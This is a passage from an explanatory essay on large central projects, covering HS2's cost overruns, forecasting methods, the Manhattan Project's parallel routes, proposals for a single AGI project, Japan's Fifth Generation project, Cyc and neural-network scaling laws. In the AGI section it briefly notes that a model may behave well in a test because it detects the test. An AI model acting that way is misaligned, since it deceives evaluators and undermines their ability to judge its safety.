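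HS2's builders finished the structure at the north end of the Chiltern tunnel several months faster than the one at the south end, partly because of what they had learned, according to Alexander. Madrid took repetition much further when it expanded its metro in the 1990s and early 2000s. It used plain, standard stations and several tunnelling machines at once, and opened dozens of stations within eight years. HS2's planners instead asked for a viaduct in the Colne Valley that would be a fitting symbol of the country's future network.

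Repetition works less well if the design keeps changing. France built dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, but the later ones cost more per unit of power, partly because engineers made them larger and altered the design. The British government argues that Sizewell C will be less risky because it will copy Hinkley Point C, a station still under construction in Somerset. That may well be true, but the Public Accounts Committee notes that no comparable station has finished on time and on budget, and that projects with the same reactor design have run up to 14 years late.

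The table can't prove that modules are the cause. Solar farms are also quick to build, need little digging and are subject to fewer safety rules than reactors. A railway can't have all these advantages, because a tunnel has to go through whatever ground lies between its two ends.

### Optimism, lies and complexity

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect things to go better than they usually do. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports a well-known experiment in which students predicted how long they would take to finish their theses. On average, they predicted 34 days and took 55. The students had no budget to win and no reason to deceive anyone, so even honest forecasts can be too optimistic.

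Planners sometimes have a reason to deceive. If two cities compete for one grant, the city with the lower estimate is more likely to get it. Flyvbjerg calls such deliberate underestimation strategic misrepresentation. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects and found that almost nine in ten had cost more than estimated, and that estimates hadn't improved in seventy years. They argued that honest forecasters would have noticed and corrected their mistakes, so lying was the best explanation.

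This argument is weaker than it looks, because overruns can be common even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose a government considers a hundred roads that will each cost £100 million. By chance, half are estimated at £80 million and half at £120 million. If the government approves only the roads with the lower estimate, all fifty overrun by 25%, even though the hundred estimates were exactly right on average. *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) makes this point against Flyvbjerg's interpretation.

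First-hand accounts provide more direct evidence of lying. The American planning researcher Martin Wachs interviewed transport forecasters who said their superiors had told them to change their numbers. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that the first budget for a public project is really just a down payment, and that the trick is to dig a hole so big that people have to pay to fill it. These accounts show that strategic misrepresentation happens, but not how often.

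At HS2, Stewart found a "desire to present an 'affordable cost'" to get through approvals, and he reports that the prices in the main contracts reflected what people thought the government could afford. He calls this optimism. An outsider can't easily tell whether an engineer who lowers an estimate for that reason believes the new number, and the engineer may not be sure either.

Complexity helps to explain why large projects cost so much and why their planners miss things, but it doesn't by itself explain why the estimates are nearly always too low. If every past railway ran into unexpected trouble with pipes and permits, planners can expect trouble on the next one and add money for it, even without knowing where it will come from. To explain an overrun, we therefore also need to know why planners didn't allow for such trouble.

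Project size does not consistently predict cost overruns. In a second paper on the 258 projects, *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (2004), Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that larger bridges and tunnels had larger percentage overruns, but they did not find this for roads and railways. Slow construction was a stronger predictor for all of these project types. This could be because wars, elections and inflation have more time to disrupt long projects, or because projects in trouble take longer.

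### Critics of the data

In *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that Flyvbjerg's 2002 paper measured overruns from an early estimate, used a sample that wasn't random, and didn't show that lying or bias was the cause. They argued that many overruns come from ordinary changes to a project as engineers learn more about it.

The size of HS2's overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured from. The 2013 estimate is about £26 billion after allowing 20% for inflation between 2011 and 2019, which makes the overrun roughly 170–210%. Measured from the 2020 estimate, the overrun is 83–103%, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same work. Love and colleagues had earlier found an average overrun of only 12% across 276 Australian projects, but they measured from when the client signed the contract, and by then the largest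 surprises have often already happened.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that overruns should be measured from the estimate at the decision to build. This seems correct for judging whether politicians had good information when they could still say no, while the contract date is better for judging the builder. Neither measurement is wrong, but people who quote an overrun without the date of the estimate leave out information that readers need to interpret it.

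The objection about samples is harder to answer. Flyvbjerg uses whatever projects have good enough records, and he argues that organisations with good records probably manage their projects better, so the true figures may be even worse. That is plausible, but researchers and auditors may also pay more attention to scandals. The large database isn't public, so outsiders can't easily check. Stewart also cites a McKinsey finding that 98% of megaprojects overrun by more than 30%, whereas almost half the projects in the database kept to budget. Some of that gap must come from which projects each group chose to count.

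The economist Albert Hirschman raised a different objection in *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967), long before these data existed. He argued that underestimating difficulties can be useful, because people also underestimate their ability to solve them. If they knew about all the problems in advance, they would never start. His example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, the bamboo it depended on flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere, planted faster-growing trees and ended up with a more varied supply than they had planned.

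Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's claim on 2,062 projects. If it were right, unexpected benefits should usually have exceeded unexpected costs, but they did in only about 22% of cases. Flyvbjerg suspects that Hirschman remembered only the projects that had recovered.

The management researcher Lavagnon Ika replied that Flyvbjerg's test rests on a misreading of Hirschman, who cared about whether a project was worth doing. A dam might be expected to cost £100 million and bring £300 million of benefits, but actually cost £150 million and bring £250 million. It would fail the test because its costs rose and its benefits fell, but the country would still be £100 million better off. Hirschman's argument works best for projects like this dam and badly for HS2, where an accurate forecast in 2020 would have shown that the railway would cost two or three times as much as it was worth.

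### Does reference class forecasting help?

Reference class forecasting means predicting a project's cost or duration from the record of similar finished projects. The planner chooses those projects, looks at how far each one exceeded its estimate, and decides how much risk of an overrun to accept. In 2004 Flyvbjerg produced guidance based on this method for the Department for Transport. Planners following it would add 40% to a railway's cost estimate if they could accept an even chance of exceeding the budget, and 57% if they could accept only a one in five chance.

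The strongest evidence for reference class forecasting comes from smaller projects. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used real project data to compare it with two standard methods, one that simulates many possible outcomes and one that extrapolates from a project's progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

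HS2 used the method and still went badly wrong. In 2020 the department started from an estimate of £35 billion. It set a target of £40 billion, only 14% above the estimate, which was meant to have an even chance of being enough. The total budget of £45 billion, only 29% above the estimate, was meant to have a 75% chance. In Flyvbjerg's later data, 28% of rail projects overrun by more than half, so a budget with a 75% chance of being enough should have been above £52 billion.

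The department may have compared HS2 with a different set of projects. Planners can also justify adding less to a cost estimate when a design is nearly finished, but HS2's design was not. Adding the 57% given in the 2004 guidance would have raised the estimate to £55 billion, about £16 billion below the bottom of the latest range.

Stewart thinks the department accepted too much risk, and he recommends targets with a 70% chance of being enough and total budgets with a 95% chance. He found that when a budget is obviously too low, people stop taking it seriously and the pressure to control costs disappears. But contractors who know that the government has set aside an extra £20 billion may find ways to spend it. A better forecast saves money mainly if it leads a government to choose a simpler railway, or not to build one, before construction starts.

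## The Manhattan Project, a central project that worked

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, run with help from Britain and Canada, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The army engineer Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the project's scientists tested a bomb in July 1945. Like High Speed 2, the project started building before its designs were ready and cost several times its early estimate. Nobody knew at the start whether a bomb would work, but the project reached its goal in under three years.

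### Money and people

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, sent President Roosevelt a plan that itemised about $500 million of spending. The project cost nearly $2 billion, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project*. After inflation, the overrun was more than 250%, larger than High Speed 2's, even when High Speed 2's is measured from 2013. Some of the extra money, though, paid for plants that weren't in the 1942 plan.

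Over 80% of the project's money went on making the explosive material. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) puts the cost of Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, at $1.19 billion. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for about 4% of the total.

The United States could afford the Manhattan Project. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, about 0.6% of what the country spent on the war. According to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, the B-29 bomber cost one and a half times as much as the atomic bomb.

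In late 1942 the project existed mostly on paper. Twenty-two months later it employed 125,310 people, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013). That many people can form about 7.9 billion pairs, but very few of those pairs needed to talk. Most of the workers built or ran the plants, and to preserve secrecy, Groves allowed them to be told only what their own jobs required. The women who adjusted the dials at one Oak Ridge plant didn't know they were separating uranium.

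### Several routes at once

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A bomb needs a material in which this chain reaction spreads extremely fast, and scientists knew of two. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium is easier to separate chemically, but it has to be made in a reactor first, and in 1942 scientists knew almost nothing about it.

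*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how Groves asked scientists in October 1942 how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25% or 50%, but they told him the estimate was right within a factor of ten. If they estimated a hundred pounds, the correct amount could be anywhere from ten to a thousand. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

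He and his colleagues responded by pursuing several routes at once, working on both uranium and plutonium and on more than one way to enrich uranium. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, had warned in May 1942 that if they dropped a method too early they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle calls the project's strategy a parallel approach, meaning that managers develop different solutions to one problem when any one of them would be enough.

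Suppose three independent routes each have a 50% chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one works is 87.5%. Pursuing all three costs up to three times as much as pursuing one. Dropping a weak route early, where possible, reduces the cost.

Trying the routes one after another would be cheaper. The managers would have a 50% chance of needing the second route and a 25% chance of needing the third, so they would pay for 1.75 routes on average. But if each route takes two years, they might wait six years for a result. Trying the routes in parallel costs more but saves time, and Lenfle thinks the managers did it mainly because the project was urgent. American leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

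Routes are rarely fully independent. The third column of the table is based on a 20% chance that some shared problem makes every route fail, for instance because no chain reaction is fast enough for a bomb. Otherwise, each route has a 62.5% chance of working, so a single route still has a 50% chance overall.

| Routes | At least one works, if independent | At least one works, with a possible shared problem | Maximum cost |
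|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 69% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 76% | 3 |
| 4 | 94% | 78% | 4 |

In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, concluded that pursuing more than three or four routes adds little.

### Plants before science

By November 1942 the project's leaders had decided to go straight from research to full-scale production. The chemical company DuPont designed and built the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, while scientists were still doing the research behind it. Groves later wrote that they always assumed success "long before there was any real basis for the assumption".

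Modern project managers usually learn to finish one phase before starting the next. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper Lenfle co-wrote, which argues that the project fundamentally broke this rule. The paper adds that experienced managers react with distaste when they hear the real story.

High Speed 2 also started construction early, and it went badly. One reason for the difference is that Groves cared more about time than money, so he could accept the cost of rebuilding a plant, whereas the ministers responsible for High Speed 2 had promised a price. They also had only one railway, so when work stopped at one site they couldn't switch to another route that was going better.

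### The crisis of 1944

Los Alamos had put most of its effort into a gun design, in which ordinary explosives fire one piece of nuclear material into another. The scientists concentrated on a plutonium gun because they could easily adapt it for uranium. In April 1944 they received their first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had been made in a particle accelerator. The neutrons released by this splitting would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. By July it was clear that the plutonium gun would never work.

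None of the uranium enrichment processes was working well enough either. The project therefore had no workable bomb design for its plutonium and too little enriched uranium for the uranium bomb it had designed.

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had kept a small group working on a second design, implosion, in which explosives surround a plutonium core and crush it. The core had to collapse almost perfectly symmetrically, which nobody had achieved. Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory around implosion in two weeks. In case the measurements were wrong, he also made sure that for the next month the laboratory could return to the plutonium gun without losing more than a month's work. The scientists settled the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July, when the bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

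Oppenheimer also helped rescue the uranium route. In June 1944 he suggested using thermal diffusion, a method the leaders had rejected, to enrich uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of a small experimental navy plant. By the spring of 1945, three processes that had started as competing methods were being used in sequence.

Lenfle thinks this combination very probably saved the uranium bomb. Engineers could connect the plants without redesigning them because only uranium passed between them, which made them nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. The simple calculation above leaves out the benefit of combining routes, which is that routes too slow on their own can succeed together.

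### What the failed cases lacked

The Manhattan Project had one goal, to build a working bomb, and everyone could agree on whether the bomb exploded. Soviet planners had no such test for whether they were producing the right mix of towels and nappies.

Physical experiments also produced quick results that were hard to distort, because even an ambitious physicist couldn't change how often plutonium atoms split. Harvest reports in China were easier to distort, and an official could claim four times the real figure. Physicists took about three months to rule out the main bomb design by testing plutonium samples, whereas the FAA expected to wait nearly six years for formal tests of its workstations.

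The project needed little cooperation from the public. The army evicted about 3,000 people from Oak Ridge and around 1,500 from Hanford, often at a few weeks' notice, but nobody else had to farm or travel differently. The project could attract workers with wages and hire companies that already knew how to build large plants. It was a state project inside a market economy, and even Mises thought such projects could work.

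The Manhattan Project could also waste a great deal, partly because it was small compared with the economy. When copper was short, the Treasury lent more than 14,000 tons of silver to make electrical conductors for Oak Ridge. A government can give one project like this priority for scarce materials, but Soviet planners couldn't do so for every factory.

Finally, Groves and Oppenheimer had the authority to change course within weeks. Authority isn't enough by itself, since Stalin and Mao had even more of it. It helped at Los Alamos because the leaders had reliable information and scientists could report, without fearing for their lives, that the main design had failed. Groves restricted information almost everywhere else in the project, but at Los Alamos Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting where scientists discussed each other's work.

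These conditions help a project reach its goal, whether or not the goal is good. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. Germany, the original reason for hurrying, had surrendered two months before the first test.

Apollo, the American programme to land people on the moon, mostly fits the list. President Kennedy set one clear goal in 1961, and NASA met it in 1969. Engineers could test rockets and capsules before the landing, and the public had to supply little except taxes. Congress accepted a very high cost, which reached about $25 billion. After a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, NASA stopped crewed flights for 21 months and redesigned the capsule. Unlike the Manhattan Project, though, Apollo did not build several routes to its goal. NASA chose a single way to reach the moon in 1962, and it had less reason to pay for rival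 routes because the underlying physics was well understood. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) draws a similar contrast between the Manhattan Project and Polaris, the American submarine missile, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process. A parallel approach is therefore one way to deal with uncertainty, but not every central project needs it.

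### Successes are a selected sample too

The earlier warning about famous failures also applies to famous successes such as the Manhattan Project. If ten governments had each started a project with a 50% chance of success, about five would have succeeded, and their leaders would look wise. Groves's project could easily have failed. If implosion had not worked, people might now cite Hanford as an example of engineers building before the science was ready.

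The bomb projects of other countries are a better test. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and China tested one in 1964, only a few years after its famine. Both states had failed at planning the production of goods such as shoes and grain but still built a bomb, which suggests that the task mattered more than the system of government. Both had an easier job than Groves because they knew a bomb was possible, and Soviet scientists also had details of the American design from spies.

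In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) counted ten countries that had started dedicated nuclear weapons projects since 1970, of which only three had succeeded. He blames many of the failures on political leaders who interfered in their scientists' work. A measurable goal and physical tests therefore don't guarantee success, although these cases fit the idea that scientists need to be able to report bad news.

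### Proposals for one AI project

Some people want governments to develop advanced AI in the same way. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Most such proposals are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

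*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against. A single project could pool staff and computers, and it would give spies fewer targets. Western companies would no longer race each other, so they would have less reason to skimp on safety. But one project might produce fewer new ideas and suffer from bureaucracy. It might also alarm China into speeding up.

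The most serious objection is that whoever controlled the only project could become extremely powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Mainly for this reason, *Should there be just one western AGI project?* very tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably be bad on balance. A compromise would let one project do the initial training of the largest models and leave competing companies to turn them into products, though it's unclear whether anyone could keep the project within those limits.

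The Manhattan Project only weakly supports the security argument. Groves kept the project secret from Germany, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the implosion design to the Soviet Union. A single project has fewer entry points to guard, but a spy who gets in may gain access to everything.

An international project might reduce the danger that one country dominates the rest. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively judges such a project feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty. Its author calls the paper a work in progress and doesn't plan to pursue it.

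As of early December 2026, no government had announced a central project to build AGI. The American government compares its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the mission's first round of funding went to 278 separate projects, 168 of them led by universities. These range from nuclear energy to new materials, so they aren't parallel routes to one goal, and a success in one can't make up for a failure in another. In October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. The announcement, in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), doesn't mention taking over AI companies.

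Commentators disagree about whether the government should take control of AI. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that AI is too dangerous to belong to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that people demand political control in every major technological revolution. That is a reason to be wary of such demands, but AI could still be more dangerous than earlier technologies.

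Seven European countries launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, on 2 December. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts its resources at over €1 billion, partly in computing time. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, which is about 11,400 processors running day and night. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost roughly $30–50 billion in today's money.

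A project shared by the United States and China looks much further away. By mid-November the two countries still had no system in operation for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

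### Which conditions an AI project would meet

A national AI project could meet some of the conditions fairly easily. Training a model takes chips, electricity and skilled staff, but doesn't require millions of people to change how they live. A rich government could afford a lot of waste, and it could give one director the authority to change course. However, Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the American government started the bomb project and understood the science, whereas private companies lead AI. The government would first have to merge rival firms, whose staff could resign. Money alone isn't enough, as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project showed in the 1980s. An international project would find it harder to give one director enough authority, because each member state might demand a share of the work and a veto over changes.

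A central project to build AGI would compare worst with the Manhattan Project in its goal and its tests. Researchers can quickly measure how well a model writes programs or solves mathematical problems, but they disagree about what would count as AGI. They also want the system to be safe, which no single experiment can establish. Unlike a plutonium sample, a model may behave well in a test because it detects the test.

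Trying several approaches in parallel is also riskier for AI than it was for the Manhattan Project. When one of Groves's routes failed, he mostly lost money, and he needed only one to succeed. A powerful AI system that fails could do harm far outside the project. If three independent systems each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is about 27%.

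## Hand-built AI: Japan's Fifth Generation project and Cyc

In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year national effort to build computers that could reason. Two years later the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down common sense, fact by fact, for a program called Cyc. Both projects assumed that people would have to spell out how an intelligent machine stores knowledge and reasons with it. Each committed early to one approach, whereas Groves had paid for several routes to the bomb because he didn't know which would work.

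### What the Fifth Generation project promised

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for the Fifth Generation project. A new laboratory called ICOT carried it out, mostly with engineers on three-year loans from computer companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

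Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, quotes ICOT's goals as he recorded them ten years earlier: to develop hardware and software for the main computer applications of the next decade, and to refute the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas. Popular accounts described a more ambitious project. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the earlier plan as an effort comparable to the moon landing, aimed at building computers that would think, talk and obey voice commands.

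ICOT based the project on logic programming, in which a program is a list of facts and rules. Suppose a program states that Ann is Ben's parent, that Ben is Cara's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The computer can work out that Ann is Cara's grandparent. Each such step is a logical inference. Many inferences don't depend on each other, so ICOT planned to divide them among hundreds of processors working at once, with a target of 100 million inferences per second. When the project began, Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, performed at most 40,000 inferences per second, according to Warren in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*.

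By 1992 ICOT had met the target. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models of parallel machine, including one with 512 processors. ICOT had also developed a programming language called KL1, an operating system, and trial programs for legal reasoning, theorem proving and biological data. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reports that some problems ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor.

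That comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary computer could have done the work equally well. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Clark (1992) asked ICOT to run its software on a standard machine and compare the two. Warren wanted a similar test against the best conventional methods.

### How ordinary computers caught up

In the 1980s chip companies began selling RISC processors, which carry out a small set of simple instructions very quickly. These processors were not designed for logic, but programmers wrote compilers that translated Prolog into their instructions efficiently. Warren found that by 1992 advanced RISC processors equalled or beat the single-processor machines ICOT had built earlier in the project. He thought commercial computers with many processors might also come close to ICOT's large parallel machines if somebody moved the software to them.

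Special hardware is risky because ordinary processors keep getting faster while engineers are building it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that engineers design a processor that runs logic programs five times as fast as anything on sale, and they take four years to get it working. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, they will be more than six times faster by then, and the special processor will already be out of date. Makers of ordinary processors can also spread the cost of the next design over a huge number of customers, whereas ICOT's machines had very few.

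*Report on ICOT* (Stickel, 1992) defended the decision. ICOT needed large parallel machines to test its ideas, nobody was selling suitable ones, and its processors ran KL1 faster than standard ones. These are good reasons to build a few test machines, but weaker reasons to make the software available only on them. Stickel himself advised ICOT to move the software to commercial computers.

The Fifth Generation project's main failure was committing to one architecture before anyone could test it. Ueda, a participant, calls logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis" in the retrospective *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018). ICOT could not fully test this hypothesis until it had built the processors, the language, the operating system and some applications, each of which depended on the others. The project had three stages, and ICOT did wait until the end of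 each to plan the next in detail. Warren still thought that the fixed timetable, milestones and hardware deliverables had prevented any real change of direction, and that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance.

The design also moved away from the original idea. A Prolog user can ask who Cara's grandparents are and leave the search to the computer. KL1 had no built-in search, and programmers had to decide which parts of a program could run at the same time. Warren considered KL1 too low-level for most users. He wasn't neutral, because his own group was developing a rival language that kept Prolog's search, but customers weren't eager to use KL1 either. Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues concluded that the applications never got beyond demonstrations and that the computer companies became disenchanted.

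The project therefore reached its most concrete target and still did worse than an available alternative. A June 1992 *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, argued that Japan's ability to stick to a long-term plan had become a liability because the industry had changed direction. The government offered the software free to anyone. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* describes a two-year follow-on project in which ICOT finally moved KL1 to ordinary computers.

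### The case for the project

Most of the researchers who evaluated the project in 1992 admired it. Warren called it a considerable success and ranked its research with that of the best comparable laboratories in America and Europe. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, thought that outsiders had overlooked the project's effect on people (*ICOT Evaluation Report*, 1992). By his account, engineers from rival companies worked together and met university researchers, an unusually large share of them earned doctorates, and several became professors. Tick admitted that he hadn't substantiated all of this and wondered whether Japan needed such a large project to get these benefits.

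The evaluators were not a random sample. Shapiro joked that a "Logic Programming Mafia" that wanted the project to continue had used the evaluation workshop to wage psychological warfare on the two ministry officials who attended. But the evaluators also criticised the hardware openly, which makes their praise for the software more believable.

Defenders also say that critics judged the project by the wrong standard. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the economic impact at "probably close to zero" but thought basic research shouldn't be judged this way, since it might have an enormous impact later. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that industrial competitiveness was never the goal. The objection is partly fair, since the press made some of the grandest promises. But the goals that Shapiro recorded included systems for the major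 applications of the 1990s, and more than thirty years after Bibel's report, the enormous impact hasn't arrived and logic programming remains a specialist tool.

### Writing down common sense

Fear of the Fifth Generation project led American companies to form a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Lenat started Cyc there in 1984 and moved it to his own company, Cycorp, ten years later.

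*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) explains why Lenat thought people had to enter the knowledge by hand. Readers know that "pen" means an enclosure in "The box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "The pen is in the box" because they already know how big boxes and both kinds of pen are. Lenat concluded that a computer couldn't learn much from text until it had this sort of background knowledge, and couldn't get that knowledge from text. He therefore planned to have people write roughly a million rules, so that from the mid-1990s the program could learn mostly by reading. He thought the chance of success was small, but he saw no alternative.

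One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. A member of staff might enter the first half as a rule:

*If A and B are people and A is looking at B, then A can see B's nose.*

The rule is false if the room is dark, if A is blind, or if B is wearing a mask or facing the other way. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, and thousands of other rules about seeing would need the same list. Instead of writing it out, Cyc's staff put each rule in a context, a group of statements that share assumptions, such as healthy people and good light. A separate context for darkness could contain the rule that you can't see anything, without contradicting the rule about noses. To use the nose rule in another context, the program had to carry over any of the rule's assumptions that the new context lacked.

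Cyc's staff added contexts to fix a problem with their original design, which put all the statements into one common pool where any two might conflict. A million statements form about 500 billion pairs, but if they are divided into 500 equal contexts, only about one billion pairs share a context. This is another example of near-decomposability, and as usual, somebody has to work out the links between the parts. Lenat compared contexts to the plates in a suit of armour, which meet at individually made joints.

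The staff had similar trouble with probabilities. At first they gave each statement a number for how certain it was. But nobody knows whether the chance of seeing someone's nose is 0.98 or 0.9998. If one person writes 0.98 for a rule and a colleague writes 0.97 for a competing one, the program will choose the first for no good reason. With dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, Lenat found the scheme unmanageable. Cyc's staff switched to treating most statements as true by default, and added statements that one was less likely than another. The program then compared the arguments for and against each conclusion.

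A good general rule could replace many specific ones. Cyc included about a thousand occupations, and the staff wrote a single rule that a person rarely has two of them unless one is a type of the other. This saved them from writing almost a million rules like "Surgeons are rarely masons".

### The knowledge pump that never started

By 1995 the staff had put about a hundred person-years into Cyc and entered roughly a million statements, or 10,000 per person-year. *Cyc*, Liu's long critical history, gives the eventual totals as 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. In 1986 Lenat had estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The labour was close to his estimate, but the number of rules was perhaps a hundred times higher, depending on what counts as a rule, and Cyc still wasn't finished.

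Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc was about to start learning for itself. According to the passages of Liu's essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), it never did. Cyc failed because the knowledge it needed grew faster than people could write it down and keep it consistent. Much of this was knowledge Hayek thought planners couldn't collect, because people use it without ever having put it into words. The plan also gave poor feedback, because nobody knew how many rules would be enough. If Cyc wasn't learning after one million rules, that could always mean it needed two million.

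Another explanation is that logical rules are the wrong form for most common sense, in which case more staff wouldn't have helped. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because Cycorp kept much of its work private. Liu complains that this secrecy left outsiders with no evidence of general intelligence. It also makes it hard to measure how useful Cyc was in the jobs it did.

Cyc had some narrow commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with financial firms on detecting insider trading. In one case, Cyc found from an old organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. It had a rule that people who sit together know each other, so it flagged a possible link. An investigator can check every step of such reasoning. But the work remained slow because Cycorp's staff still had to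 interview experts and study documents for each customer.

Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make this kind of AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it.

### Systems that nobody designs in detail

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are calculations with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The designers choose an architecture (the layout of the calculation), an objective (such as predicting the next word of a text), and the data. The parameters start out random. Training software runs text through the network, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would improve the predictions. It repeats this many thousands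 of times.

Training sets a neural network's parameters, so nobody decides which ones will store the size of a pen or plans how they will fit with those that deal with grammar. If training changes one part of the network, later adjustments change the other parts to suit it. Cyc's staff had to fit the rules together by hand, and every new rule could create more work on the old ones.

Lenat was wrong about how much a machine could learn from text alone. He wrote that statistics could not determine who "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, answered about 88% of a standard set of such questions correctly, although some of them had probably appeared in its training data. Lenat's judgement was more reasonable in 1984, when computers were far slower and there was no web to collect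 text from.

The method has its own drawbacks. A person can find a false rule in Cyc and delete it, but a neural network's mistake may be spread over millions of parameters. AI companies also still rely on a lot of manual work, paying large numbers of people to write sample answers and grade the network's attempts. But graders don't have to work out what produced a bad answer, because training adjusts the parameters.

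### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so its builders want to know in advance what they will get. They can forecast the model's loss surprisingly well. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, averaged over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a sample. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln(p), so a perfect prediction scores zero. As models grow and train on more data, loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law.

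Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, most of them fairly small, and fitted this curve:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. The researchers, at DeepMind (now part of Google DeepMind), used their results to plan a model called Chinchilla. It was a quarter of the size of an older model, Gopher, and was trained on nearly five times as much text, using about the same amount of computing.

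| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from too few parameters | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from too little data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss, including the 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

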